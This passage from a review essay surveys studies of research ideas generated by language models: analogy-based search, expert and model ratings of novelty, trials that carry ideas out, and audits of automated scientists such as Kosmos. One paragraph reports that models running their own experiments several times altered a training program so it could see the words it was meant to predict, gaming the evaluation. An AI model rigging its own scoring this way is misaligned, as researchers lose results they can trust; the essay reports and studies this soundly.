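Originality and utility were almost unrelated (correlation of −0.08). Raters' views on whether an idea deserved investment correlated most strongly with its utility (0.71), followed by originality (0.23) and feasibility (0.11).

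A comparison of the most original tenth of people's ideas with the most original tenth of the models' ideas shows what could go wrong. The table shows how much higher the models' ideas scored:

| Rating | Ideas from user needs | Ideas from assigned sources |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | +0.32 | no clear difference |
| Feasibility | no clear difference | +0.26 |
| Utility | no clear difference | +0.81 |

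When the source was assigned, people's most original ideas were as original as the models' but much less useful. One person used a pickle to design a desk that is green, smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed. Raters gave the desk 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for utility. People often copied a source's appearance, whereas the models more often borrowed a function. One model, asked for a car inspired by a pickle, proposed brine capsules that would seal scratches in the paint.

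One of the researchers scored all 1,400 ideas from assigned sources on a scale from 1 (a purely surface feature) to 5 (a purely structural one). Among people's ideas, a one-point increase was associated with 0.21 more points for utility but only 0.06 more for originality. Only one person did the scoring, but the results suggest that relational similarity does more to make an idea useful than to make it original.

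Liu and colleagues also measured the distance between each product and source, using embeddings of sentences from the Wikipedia articles on both. More distant pairs tended to produce more original ideas from both people and models. Pairing an octopus with a car led to unusual designs, while pairing a sofa with a sneaker led to extra cushioning. For the two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, assigning sources had no clear effect across all pairs, but it raised originality by 0.12 points in the more distant half and by 0.24 points in the most distant tenth.

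These results give some support to systems that treat distance between embeddings as a sign of originality. But they concern how novel household products seem to ordinary people, and the pickle desk shows that an idea can score highly without being useful.

### A false analogy can prompt a good idea

Because the sources were random, the increase in originality is not evidence that the products and sources had anything relevant in common. A pickle, for example, has no particular bearing on car design until someone invents a connection. The random products in Hope and colleagues' experiment also prompted good ideas without being analogous to the products people were redesigning.

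An analogy can serve as an argument or as inspiration. In an argument, the resemblance between two systems is a reason to believe that what works in one will work in the other. As inspiration, the resemblance only prompts an idea, and the reasons to believe it must come from elsewhere. Ordinary cooling fins release heat into their surroundings without converting it into mechanical energy, so the paper on fins is no evidence that nanoscale fins could do so. Whether they would work depends on physics that the paper doesn't discuss, and the paper would have prompted the idea even if they failed.

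The flammable electrolyte is a similar case. The match is wrong as an argument for a safer battery, but it could still be useful as inspiration, because a researcher who learns what makes an electrolyte burn more easily also learns what to avoid.

The share of analogies that prompt ideas doesn't measure precision, because a system could inspire many people with connections that are all false. A sound connection might also inspire nobody because its usefulness is obvious or its vocabulary unfamiliar. To show that an analogy contributes more than a change of subject, an experiment needs to compare it with unrelated material that is equally unfamiliar. Hope and colleagues included random products, but Kang and colleagues compared analogies only with keyword results. Kang and colleagues' statistical analysis suggested, however, that the degree of match, rather than a paper's novelty to the reader,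 explained part of the difference in creative adaptations.

There are good reasons to tolerate loose analogies when the aim is to generate ideas. A bad suggestion takes a reader a few minutes to dismiss, while a good one may open a line of research, and someone will have to test it anyway. A strict filter could also remove the suggestions that require the most imagination. Liu and colleagues point out that people judge feasibility by the solutions they can currently picture, so an idea may seem impossible only because nobody has yet found a way to build it.

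Researchers can be too strict as well. In a second set of case studies, Kang and colleagues let six researchers search freely. One studied how nuclear power plant operators handle complex tasks, and the system returned papers on scheduling in computer networks. The researcher said that had these papers appeared elsewhere, they would probably have seemed irrelevant, and the researcher would have skipped them. After reading further, the researcher adapted the scheduling methods to assign tasks to operators and allow for their rest.

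Reading the suggestions takes time. In Kang and colleagues' main experiment, each researcher went through about 45 papers in an hour and a half, or at most two minutes per paper. About a third of the papers from the purpose-based search prompted an idea, or about one idea for every six minutes of reading. Ideas might come more slowly in ordinary use, because the researchers had agreed to consider every paper and the team had already removed about a quarter of the search results as obviously irrelevant. A later version of the system worked without this screening, and 41 percent of its top 20 results didn't share even the general goal of the researcher's problem. More recent models could probably do much of the screening, though they would need to avoid discarding papers like those on scheduling.

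At two minutes each, the 12,512 candidates on Preiss's filtered COVID-19 list would take about 417 hours to read, or more than ten working weeks. Candidates also need to be tested after they are read. Kang and colleagues did not test whether any of the 56 ideas from the purpose-based search worked, and building a single nanoscale fin would take far longer than reading the abstract that inspired it.

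## Ratings of research ideas written by language models

Few generated ideas are tested in a laboratory, so researchers mostly judge them as written proposals. Experts review proposals without knowing who or what wrote them, language models score proposals or pick the better of two, and some systems measure how far an idea's embedding lies from those of earlier papers. These ratings are most often meant to measure novelty, but a spurious analogy can be novel because nobody has had a reason to publish it.

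### Blind review by experts

The best-known comparison of human and generated ideas is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto. In 2024 they recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each and 79 to review the ideas. All the ideas were about prompting, or finding better ways to instruct a language model, and each addressed one of seven topics, such as bias or factual accuracy. A program running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied an idea on the same topic for each human idea. Si chose a second set of 49 from the program's output by hand, because the program ranked its own ideas unreliably.

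All the ideas followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in a common style. In a small test, experts could then tell human ideas from generated ones no better than by guessing. The reviewers wrote 298 reviews, spent about half an hour on each and scored the ideas from 1 to 10:

| Rating | Human ideas | Generated, ranked by the program | Generated, chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
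| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The difference in novelty held up in three separate statistical analyses, while the small differences in feasibility could be due to chance. The researchers probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 researchers, 37 came up with their idea specifically for the study, and on average all 49 ranked their ideas in the top 43 percent of those they had worked on. The generated proposals were about 30 percent longer than the human ones, which may have made them look more thorough.

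Reviewers often disagreed about which ideas were good. Si, Yang and Hashimoto used half of the reviewers to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other half sorted those ideas into high and low the same way. The two halves agreed 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Agreement by the same measure was 72 percent for papers about language models submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, where reviewers can see experimental results. The best language-model judge in the study matched the reviewers 53 percent of the time.

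The overall score correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85) but almost not at all with feasibility (0.10). An idea that sounded new and exciting could therefore score well even if reviewers doubted it was feasible.

### Old ideas under new names

Reviewers who score novelty don't necessarily search for an idea's source. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts generated research documents and asked them to assume that each had copied earlier work and to find the source. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals from Si, Yang and Hashimoto's program, four examples those researchers had published, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that also runs experiments and writes up the results.

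The experts gave a 5 if the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, a 4 if it borrowed a significant part from two or three papers, and a 1 if it was completely original. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the earlier papers whether they agreed. Counting only the scores they confirmed, 14 percent of the documents scored 5 and 10 percent scored 4. Including cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach them raises the total from 24 to 36 percent. Only two of the 50 documents scored 1.

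An expert who expects copying may overestimate it, and in four cases the original authors lowered the score by two points or more. The 24 percent figure already includes those corrections. A greater weakness is that the experts did not search human proposals for borrowed ideas in the same way. The study therefore shows that many generated ideas only look new, but it can't show whether language models recycle ideas more than people do.

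One of the copied documents was among the four published examples and had passed the earlier study's blind review. It proposed a way to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answers, using a "resonance graph". Every component corresponded to part of a 2023 paper, where the same object is called a "weighted adjacency matrix". That paper's authors confirmed the match.

Automatic checks missed most such cases. The program that wrote the proposals looks for similar papers and discards any proposal that matches one, but this removes only about 1 percent of its output. Gupta and Pruthi also gave the 12 confirmed cases to OpenScholar, a search system that combines passage embeddings with keyword search. It suggested four or five related papers for each case and included the true source for only one.

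A larger test shows that the step that failed was finding the copied paper. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals. Language models given a proposal together with its source recognised the copying in 89 percent of cases. When they had to search for the source themselves, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 51 percent and GPT-4o in 69 percent. Retrieval was also the weaker step in the searches for transferable papers.

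### Why distance is a poor measure of novelty

Using vectors to measure novelty is an older practice than using language models to generate ideas. According to Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, a method from 2017 represented journals as vectors and treated low cosine similarity between them as a sign of novelty. A simple version for texts subtracts an idea's highest cosine similarity to any earlier paper from 1:

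$$\text{novelty}(x)=1-\max_p\,\cos(x,p)$$

This can go wrong in both directions. Suppose an old paper has a language model answer the same question several times, stores the similarity of the answers in a matrix, and treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. One new proposal describes the same method in terms of resonance. Another uses the old paper's vocabulary but argues that close agreement can reveal a memorised mistake, which nobody has suggested before. With invented word counts, the calculation gives:

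| Text | "answer" | "similarity" | "matrix" | "resonance" | "graph" | Cosine to old paper | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old paper | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Old idea, new words | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| New idea, old words | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The copy scores 0.81 and the new idea scores 0.03. Learned embeddings give many synonyms similar vectors, so their errors should be less extreme. But a coined term such as "resonance graph" has no established synonyms for a model to learn.

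Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found evidence of the opposite error. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 research questions that language models reconstructed from 746 recent computer science papers. Six models read the earlier work each paper built on and proposed five questions of their own. One of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written the reconstructed questions. When a question drew on a single earlier paper, the human authors' reconstructed questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 to that paper's contributions, and the models' questions averaged 0.55 to 0.60. With a second embedding model, the averages were 0.54 for the human authors' questions and 0.40 to 0.48 for the models'.

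The models' questions were more novel than the authors' when measured by distance. But experts who compared a sample of them with the authors' questions found the authors' less obvious, and described many of the models' questions as small changes to the earlier work. A good question may stay close to the vocabulary of earlier papers because it addresses exactly what they left open. The reconstruction may also have contributed to the difference in distance, since it started from the passages where the authors discuss those papers.

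### Language models as judges

Sinhahajari and colleagues also had two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, score the questions. When the judges saw one question at a time, both gave the best of GPT-5.5's five questions a higher score for non-obviousness than the authors' question in 27 percent of cases. When they saw all the questions side by side, this rose to 49 percent. For 50 cases, two experts compared the authors' question with the best of GPT-5.5's questions without knowing which was which:

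| Judge | Generated question less obvious | Authors' question less obvious | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other in 60 percent of cases, while agreement between an expert and a language model ranged from 22 to 40 percent. Choosing the best of five probably helped the generated questions, especially if the choice relied on language models' scores. But that would not explain why both experts preferred the authors' questions.

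The experts said that many generated questions imitated the form of a research gap but were narrow. Gemini missed this weakness when asked to rate novelty, but could detect it when asked directly how closely a question was tied to one paper, dataset or measurement. On a scale from 0 to 3, it gave the authors' questions 0.47 and the models' questions between 1.00 and 1.55.

Schopf and Färber's benchmark, RINoBench, compares language models' novelty ratings with those of conference reviewers. It contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, each with a novelty score from 1 ("not novel") to 5 based on the reviews. Seven language models rated the ideas in the test set, using the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers for each idea. The best, GPT-5, reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 17.2 out of 100 when averaged over the five novelty levels.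 No model correctly identified any of the 15 ideas that were not novel.

These results are poor. Given the number of ideas at each level, picking a level at random would give an F1 score of about 18.5, and answering 3 every time would give an average error of 0.86 points, less than the 0.93 of the best models. Yet the models' written explanations contained most of the arguments the reviewers had made. The models could list what was old and what was new in an idea but could not turn the list into the right score. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the reviewers had read whole papers, including the results, while the models saw only a summary of the idea. Stronger models have also appeared since.

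A judge's verdict can also depend on wording unrelated to the idea. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested six judges on pairs of ideas. One idea in each pair came from a highly rated ICLR 2026 paper whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. In one set, the other was Claude Sonnet 4.5's response to a simple request for a novel idea in the same area. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed the generated idea was less novel. To check this, a computer science professor judged 30 pairs, including 25 that the strongest judge had got wrong, and preferred the human idea every time.

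One version of the instructions stated that conference reviewers had found only one of the two ideas novel, and asked the judge which one it was. Another version left out the reviewers and asked only which idea was novel. Switching from the first version to the second lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50 percent, and changed its verdict on 55.8 percent of the pairs. Its verdicts are unstable whether or not the assumption about generated ideas holds, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

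Rewording the judge's instructions also affects comparisons between systems that generate ideas. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model, rewording changed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. The stronger model's share of wins moved by as much as 29 percentage points, so a new system's reported advantage in novelty may depend heavily on the judge's instructions.

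Judges did better in some setups. Claude Opus 4.6, judging one idea at a time, reached an F1 score of 89 on the set that included generated ideas. Giving judges related papers helped some and made little difference to others. In one case, a judge correctly rated a combination of two concepts as novel, but reversed its rating after receiving separate papers on each concept. In another, a judge correctly described an idea as a combination of known components, but rated it as novel after receiving papers that didn't contain the whole combination.

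Both errors matter for transfer, which nearly always combines things that already exist. Researchers had written about data assimilation in weather forecasting and about epidemic forecasting before anyone connected the two. A judge that checks only whether the components already exist would reject every such idea, while one that checks only whether the exact combination has been published would accept any unpublished pairing, however arbitrary.

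### When judges agree with experts

More recent results are more favourable to language-model judges. In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a database of findings and open problems from AI research that helps language models generate ideas. To check their judges, they asked three experts to score 72 ideas from six systems on six qualities, including novelty, importance and soundness. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and those of Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, at 0.43.

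This is consistent with the findings from RQ-Bench. All 72 ideas came from language models, so the test shows that GPT-6 Astra ranks generated ideas roughly as experts do. A correlation stays the same if a judge adds a point to every score, so a judge could agree with experts about which generated ideas are better and still overrate all of them compared with human ideas. GPT-6 Astra is also newer than the judges in the other studies.

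In *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a similar check covered 50 proposals from nine systems. The scores of two experts had a correlation of 0.56, and those of the three best judges had correlations between 0.51 and 0.59 with the experts' average. These numbers look equivalent, but an average is less noisy than one person's scores and so easier to match. If any two experts have a correlation of $r$, a third expert should have a correlation with their average of

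$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1+r)/2}}$$

For 0.56 this is 0.63, so the judges did slightly worse than another expert probably would have.

In the InsightPro test, GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts as much as they agreed with each other on every quality except soundness, which covers whether the assumptions are clear and the expected results follow from the proposed mechanism. Soundness is the closest of the six qualities to a measure of whether an analogy is spurious, and it is also the one the experts agreed on least.

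Soundness scores depend on how much detail a proposal contains. Liu, Yang and colleagues had a system expand short descriptions of ideas into full research plans without changing the central claim or mechanism. For ideas from the single-agent version, GPT-6 Astra's average soundness score rose from 3.58 to 4.12 out of 5, and Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 3.47 to 3.80. Contribution scores hardly changed. Some of the increase in soundness may be deserved, because the system could look up more evidence while writing the plan. But expanding an idea could also make a spurious analogy more convincing. A detailed plan for locating brain activity by the arrival times of its signals, as in the earthquake analogy of Shen and colleagues, would still depend on differences in arrival time that don't exist.

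### Ideas that interest research leaders

Some researchers ask experts how interesting an idea is instead of how novel. Khosrowi's *Automating Pursuitworthiness* describes the largest such study, in which Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn tested SciMuse, a system that suggests research projects using a graph of scientific concepts and a language model. More than 100 research group leaders from the Max Planck Society rated 4,400 of its ideas, in fields across the natural and social sciences. They gave nearly a quarter of the ideas a 4 or 5 out of 5, and gave 394 of them, about 9 percent of the total, a 5.

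Gu and Krenn then used the ratings to train two systems that predict how interesting a new idea will seem, so that experts need not read every suggestion. These predictions can help researchers decide what to read first, but they can't separate sound connections from spurious ones, because the systems were trained only on how interesting the leaders found each idea. The leaders presumably considered whether an idea could work, but an unexpected link between two fields may be interesting mainly because it is unexpected. Researchers could measure what the concept graph contributes by mixing in ideas that the same language model wrote from randomly paired concepts and comparing the ratings.

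Khosrowi also warns that systems that recommend research can influence which discoveries researchers pursue, as well as predict them. If leaders fund the ideas that a system ranks highly, later papers will contain more of those ideas. A test that checks the system's predictions against later papers would then count its influence as predictive accuracy.

### Why spurious connections can score highly on novelty

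The researchers behind IdeaScientist tested directly how borrowing from other fields affects novelty ratings. Their system finds a weakness in existing solutions to a problem, looks for a mechanism that overcame a similar weakness elsewhere, and writes a proposal. They compared a version that searched only the problem's own field with one that searched other fields too. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored the proposals out of 100:

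| Measure | Own field only | Other fields included |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty compared with papers in the same field | 36.3 | 67.0 |
| Non-obviousness of the mechanism | 33.5 | 35.7 |

For the second measure, the judge worked out its own solutions from closely related papers, then scored how far the proposal went beyond them. Searching other fields nearly doubled the first score but barely changed the second. An idea from another field will almost automatically look unlike the papers in its new field, whether or not it contains an insight that a specialist would have missed.

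A proposal can also look novel because it has strayed from the problem. Liu, Tao and colleagues used several existing systems for comparison, including SciAgents, which Ghafarollahi and Buehler designed to develop hypotheses from connections in a knowledge graph. When SciAgents ran on the language model Gemma-4-31B, its proposals scored 54.9 for novelty within their field, while those of six other existing systems scored between 11 and 22. But its proposals scored only 52 for relevance to the problem, compared with at least 90 for the others, and 35 for soundness, compared with at least 51. When SciAgents ran on Qwen3.6-27B, relevance rose to 96 and novelty fell to 9.

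Novelty and relevance don't have to conflict. An untrained version of IdeaScientist using Gemma-4-31B scored 64 for novelty within the field and 95 for relevance. However, the SciAgents result shows that a novelty score can't distinguish an original answer from an answer to a different question.

Choosing ideas for their novelty can increase the share of spurious ones. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 connections, of which 100 are real. Researchers have already published most of the real ones but had less reason to publish the spurious ones, so 20 percent of the real connections and 60 percent of the spurious ones are new. A perfect novelty filter would keep 20 real connections and 540 spurious ones, reducing the share that are real from 10 to 3.6 percent. The filter is still useful because the 80 real connections it removes were already known. But the more of a field's real connections researchers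 have published, the more a novelty filter needs a separate test of validity.

Ratings can provide part of that test. Experts can recognise a known idea under a new name, a proposal that doesn't address its problem, or an assumption that contradicts established facts. Specific questions make such faults easier to find, as the experts' search for copied work and Gemini's scores for narrowness both showed. If an idea passes these checks, raters still have to guess whether it will work. In the 2024 study, reviewers tended to expect ideas they considered more novel to be more effective (a correlation of 0.36), and they expected generated ideas to be slightly more effective than human ones. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out human and generated ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

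## What happened when proposed ideas were carried out

Reviewers reading a proposal have to guess whether the idea will work. Carrying out the idea shows whether it does, but takes so much time that researchers seldom test more than one or two generated ideas. Si and colleagues ran the first large trial, in which 43 researchers each carried out one idea.

### The same ideas before and after testing

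The ideas came from the 2024 rating study, so each already had scores from blind review. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of them and researchers had written 19. The participants chose topics they knew, and Si and colleagues then randomly assigned each participant an anonymous idea. Participants could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, then submitted their code and a four-page paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

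| Rating (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Generated ideas, before | Generated ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Once carried out, the generated ideas fell by one to two points on all four ratings, while the human ideas fell only in overall score. The difference between the two groups' declines is unlikely to be due to chance on any rating. It is less certain that the human ideas ended up better. Their final averages are higher, but with only 43 ideas, the differences could be due to chance. Treating all 181 reviews as independent makes the differences statistically significant on every rating except novelty, but this ignores the fact that each project received several reviews.

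Neither the human ideas nor the generated ones worked especially well. Both groups averaged between 3 and 5 for effectiveness on the review form, where a 3 means that a method mostly just matches existing ones and a 5 means mixed results with small gains. Reviewers had expected about that from the human ideas but considerably more from the generated ones.

Chance may have exaggerated the difference between the generated and human ideas' losses in score. The generated ideas in the trial had an average expected effectiveness of 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for all the generated ideas in the 2024 study. The human ideas in the trial averaged 4.83, compared with 5.13 for all the human ideas in that study. If those differences were accidental, later scores would tend to move back towards the 2024 averages whatever the experiments found. Measured from the 2024 averages, the generated ideas lost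 about 1.4 points and the human ideas about 0.35, which reduces the difference between the losses from 1.8 points to about 1.0.

Si and colleagues tested several explanations for this result. One was that participants might have put less care into the generated ideas, on which they spent an average of 94 hours, compared with 113 on the human ones. But reviewers rated the two groups of projects almost equally for code quality and for how closely they followed the original ideas.

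Changes made while carrying out the generated ideas might also have weakened them. Participants made about three changes per idea in both groups, all to experimental details. One participant had to drop a dataset that didn't exist. In six generated ideas, participants replaced the planned human evaluation with automatic scoring to save time and money. One of these had excited reviewers largely because native speakers of several languages would rate the results. But leaving out all six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

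The best-supported explanation for the falling scores is that experiments reveal weaknesses that aren't visible in a proposal. Before the experiments, reviewers often wrote that an idea would be exciting if it worked. Afterwards, they noticed weak comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that did no better than a simple instruction. One generated idea used analogies to reduce social bias in a language model's answers. A reviewer had warned that it might not work and might teach researchers nothing. After testing, its overall score was 4.0, which the review form defines as a rejection at a major conference. This explains why scores fell in general, but not why they fell less for human ideas. Perhaps researchers have a better sense of what tends to work, which doesn't show in a written proposal.

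The earlier ratings also barely predicted which ideas would succeed. The correlation between expected and measured effectiveness was 0.17 for the generated ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. For the generated ideas, the correlation between excitement ratings before and after the ideas were carried out was −0.32. With so few ideas, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero, and disagreement among reviewers would make any real relationship look weaker. Still, a laboratory that chose among these proposals by how exciting they sounded would have gained no visible advantage.

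The rule against changing the method made the comparison fair, but it also made the trial unlike ordinary research. Li and Chen (2026) point out in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one its authors started with, because they revise it as results come in. Some of the weak ideas might have led to better ones. The trial also covered only ways of prompting language models, so it tests how well ratings predict results but provides little evidence on whether borrowing from distant fields works.

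### Newer models that carry out their own ideas

Researchers don't appear to have repeated this trial with newer models. Instead, they have let the models run the experiments as well as propose the ideas. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, had Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 propose changes to two training programs, write the code and run it. After each round, the models received the results and proposed more ideas.

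| Task | Starting program | Best generated idea | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on mathematics problems after a fixed training time | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to train a small language model to a set standard | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The best generated ideas clearly improved on the starting programs, but they were selected from many, as each model proposed 500 ideas for the first task and 800 for the second. The winning idea in mathematics was to simplify the standard training method and then carefully adjust its settings, which is useful but hardly new. Its score was the highest accuracy reached at any point in a run, measured on the same problems used to choose among ideas, so it may overstate how well the idea would do on new problems.

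The score from running an idea can be misleading. During development, models several times altered the language-model program so that it had access to the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers then prevented the models from changing the evaluation. Whether an idea produces a result also depends on which model implements it. On the mathematics task, 84 percent of Sonnet's ideas produced a result when Sonnet implemented them, but only 42 percent did when GPT-5 implemented them.

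In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on eight small machine-learning competitions. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed 288 changes to working programs and implemented them. To get a mix of outcomes, the researchers asked for improvements half the time and, the other half, for plausible changes that would lower the score.

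| Model | Score rose when the model tried to raise it | Score rose when the model tried to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 52% | 27% |

Fable's 88 percent is impressive, but it came from single changes to middling programs with plenty of room for improvement, and each run had to finish within 15 minutes. A research idea that needs a hundred hours of work is much less certain to succeed.

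Bansal and colleagues also had five models predict each result in advance. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the result for 82 percent of the changes. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.7 with the results, and under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea it ranked highest would give about 70 percent of the gain from the best available idea. Its predictions were far better than the reviewers' in the human trial. However, Opus had the complete program and the exact code change, and its predictions were worse when it had only a description of the idea. It also made some large errors. For example, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change that was meant to make a dog-breed classifier worse. Opus predicted a large drop in the score, but the score rose by nearly as much.

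### Borrowing methods through explicit analogies

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an analogy, but Shen and colleagues, whose system compared brain activity to earthquakes, come closer. Their system has a language model map a problem to another field, then use the mapping to look for an existing solution there. For comparison, they had the models choose other relevant fields and search them without drawing an analogy, or simply suggest solutions.

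The 50 test problems came from biomedical papers that had borrowed an idea from elsewhere. A language model rewrote each problem to remove hints about the source. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then each proposed 50 solutions per problem with each method, or 150 in total.

Shen and colleagues measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly distinct items a set contains. It starts from a table of the cosine similarities between all $n$ solutions, divided by $n$. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of that table, the score is

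$$V=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

For two solutions whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of $c$, the eigenvalues are $(1+c)/2$ and $(1-c)/2$. The score is 2 when the cosine is 0, about 1.4 when it is 0.8, and 1 when the embeddings are identical.

| Measure | Simple request | Other fields, no analogy | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct solutions among 150, by Vendi score | 5.8 | 8.3 | about 16 |
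| Novel according to a language model | 2–9% | 22–38% | 50–69% |
| Reasonable according to human raters | not rated | 86% | 67% |

The analogies roughly doubled the diversity of the solutions, but this diversity was measured with embeddings, so the measure shares their weaknesses. Cosine similarity may count one method as two when it goes by different names, as the Kalman filter does. The measure can also give high scores to irrelevant answers, because a list of unrelated methods from randomly chosen fields would be very diverse.

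The novelty scores have a similar flaw. The judge checked whether anyone had already applied the solution to the problem, so a solution that makes no sense for that problem could count as novel. The researchers used SPECTER embeddings to choose ten papers in which the judge could look for earlier uses, but these embeddings are poorly suited to finding the same method in another field.

Four biomedical AI researchers compared 50 pairs of solutions, with two people judging each pair. They judged the analogy-based solution more novel 78 percent of the time, but considered it reasonable less often than the other one. They also agreed only slightly more than chance about which analogy-based solutions were reasonable (a kappa of 0.16, compared with 0.42 for the others). The instructions were also lenient, because a solution could count as reasonable even if it needed modification.

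To see whether such solutions work, Shen and colleagues had a coding agent implement one for each of four problems:

| Problem | Borrowed idea | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How individual cells respond to a chemical | Mixtures of different types of consumer, from economics | Error in the predicted range of responses fell from 1.65 to 0.13 when combined with an existing model |
| Which cells are signalling to each other | Signal-to-noise ratio, from telecommunications | Best of 15 methods on one of two measures |
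| How the two halves of a mouse's brain influence each other | A method for finding causes in time series, through a comparison with network traffic | Correlation with later behaviour of 0.34, compared with 0.32 for the published method |
| How short strands of synthetic genetic material behave | Tables of a chess piece's value on each square | Improved a simple model in 11 of 12 comparisons, and matched or beat the best published result in 4 |

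These results on published benchmarks are real but uneven. In the first case, the borrowed model alone predicted the average response poorly, scoring 0.08 compared with 0.47 for the existing model. Combining the two models kept the strengths of both. The third case shows agreement with a published method more than an improvement on it, because the two correlations are nearly equal and each could be zero given the margin of error. In the fourth, the gains over the best published results were no larger than the reported variation, and the published methods remained far ahead on several other datasets.

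It is also unclear how much the analogies contributed. Mixture models are standard tools in statistics, and biologists have long scored genetic sequences with tables that give each letter a value at each position. A specialist could have reached either idea without thinking of consumers or chess. A fairer test would have the model solve each problem with and without the mapping of objects and relations, using the same outside field both times, and then implement both solutions.

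Shen and colleagues describe each implemented idea only as "one promising solution". They don't say how many candidates they considered or what made the chosen one promising, and they report no failed implementations. They also used a different search system, Perplexity Deep Research, for these cases because the other models had invented sources and code. The four cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often the 2026 system succeeds.

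Reporting only the best of several attempts can make a method of generating ideas look much more successful than it is. Suppose a borrowed method has a 30 percent chance of improving some published measure. The chance of succeeding on four problems out of four is less than 1 percent if researchers pick one method per problem in advance, but 48 percent if they try five per problem and report the best. Nothing indicates that Shen and colleagues did this, but without a count of attempts, four successes are compatible with very different success rates.

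### Facts and interpretations in Kosmos's reports

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) checked their own automated scientist by examining everything it asserted instead of its best ideas. The system, also called Kosmos, receives a dataset and a research goal, then spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and writing reports. On average, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers per run.

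The researchers extracted 102 statements from three reports and asked independent scientists to check them. The scientists did not see the code or papers on which Kosmos had relied. They had to reproduce each statement or find support for it themselves. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
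| Finding from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The synthesis statements matter most for discovery because they combine separate findings into an explanation. A spurious connection would most likely appear in these statements, and could appear even if every fact used were correct. Few of the statements were syntheses, so the overall figure of 79.4 percent barely reflects this weakness.

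With only 19 statements, the true rate behind the 57.9 percent could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 percent. All 19 came from the same three reports. Syntheses are also harder to check than analyses. A scientist can rerun an analysis, but the literature may neither support nor contradict a new explanation, and the audit allowed only the verdicts "supported" and "refuted".

In one of its successful runs, a study of chemical changes in the brains of cooled mice, Kosmos interpreted the data further than they allowed. It closely matched a team's then-unpublished findings, including the conclusion that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then ruled out that the brain was making more of them from scratch, because it found no strong correlation between the raw materials and the products. But the dataset recorded only how much of each substance was present at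 one moment, not how fast the brain was producing it, so it couldn't settle that question, as Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge.

### Laboratory tests of Co-Scientist

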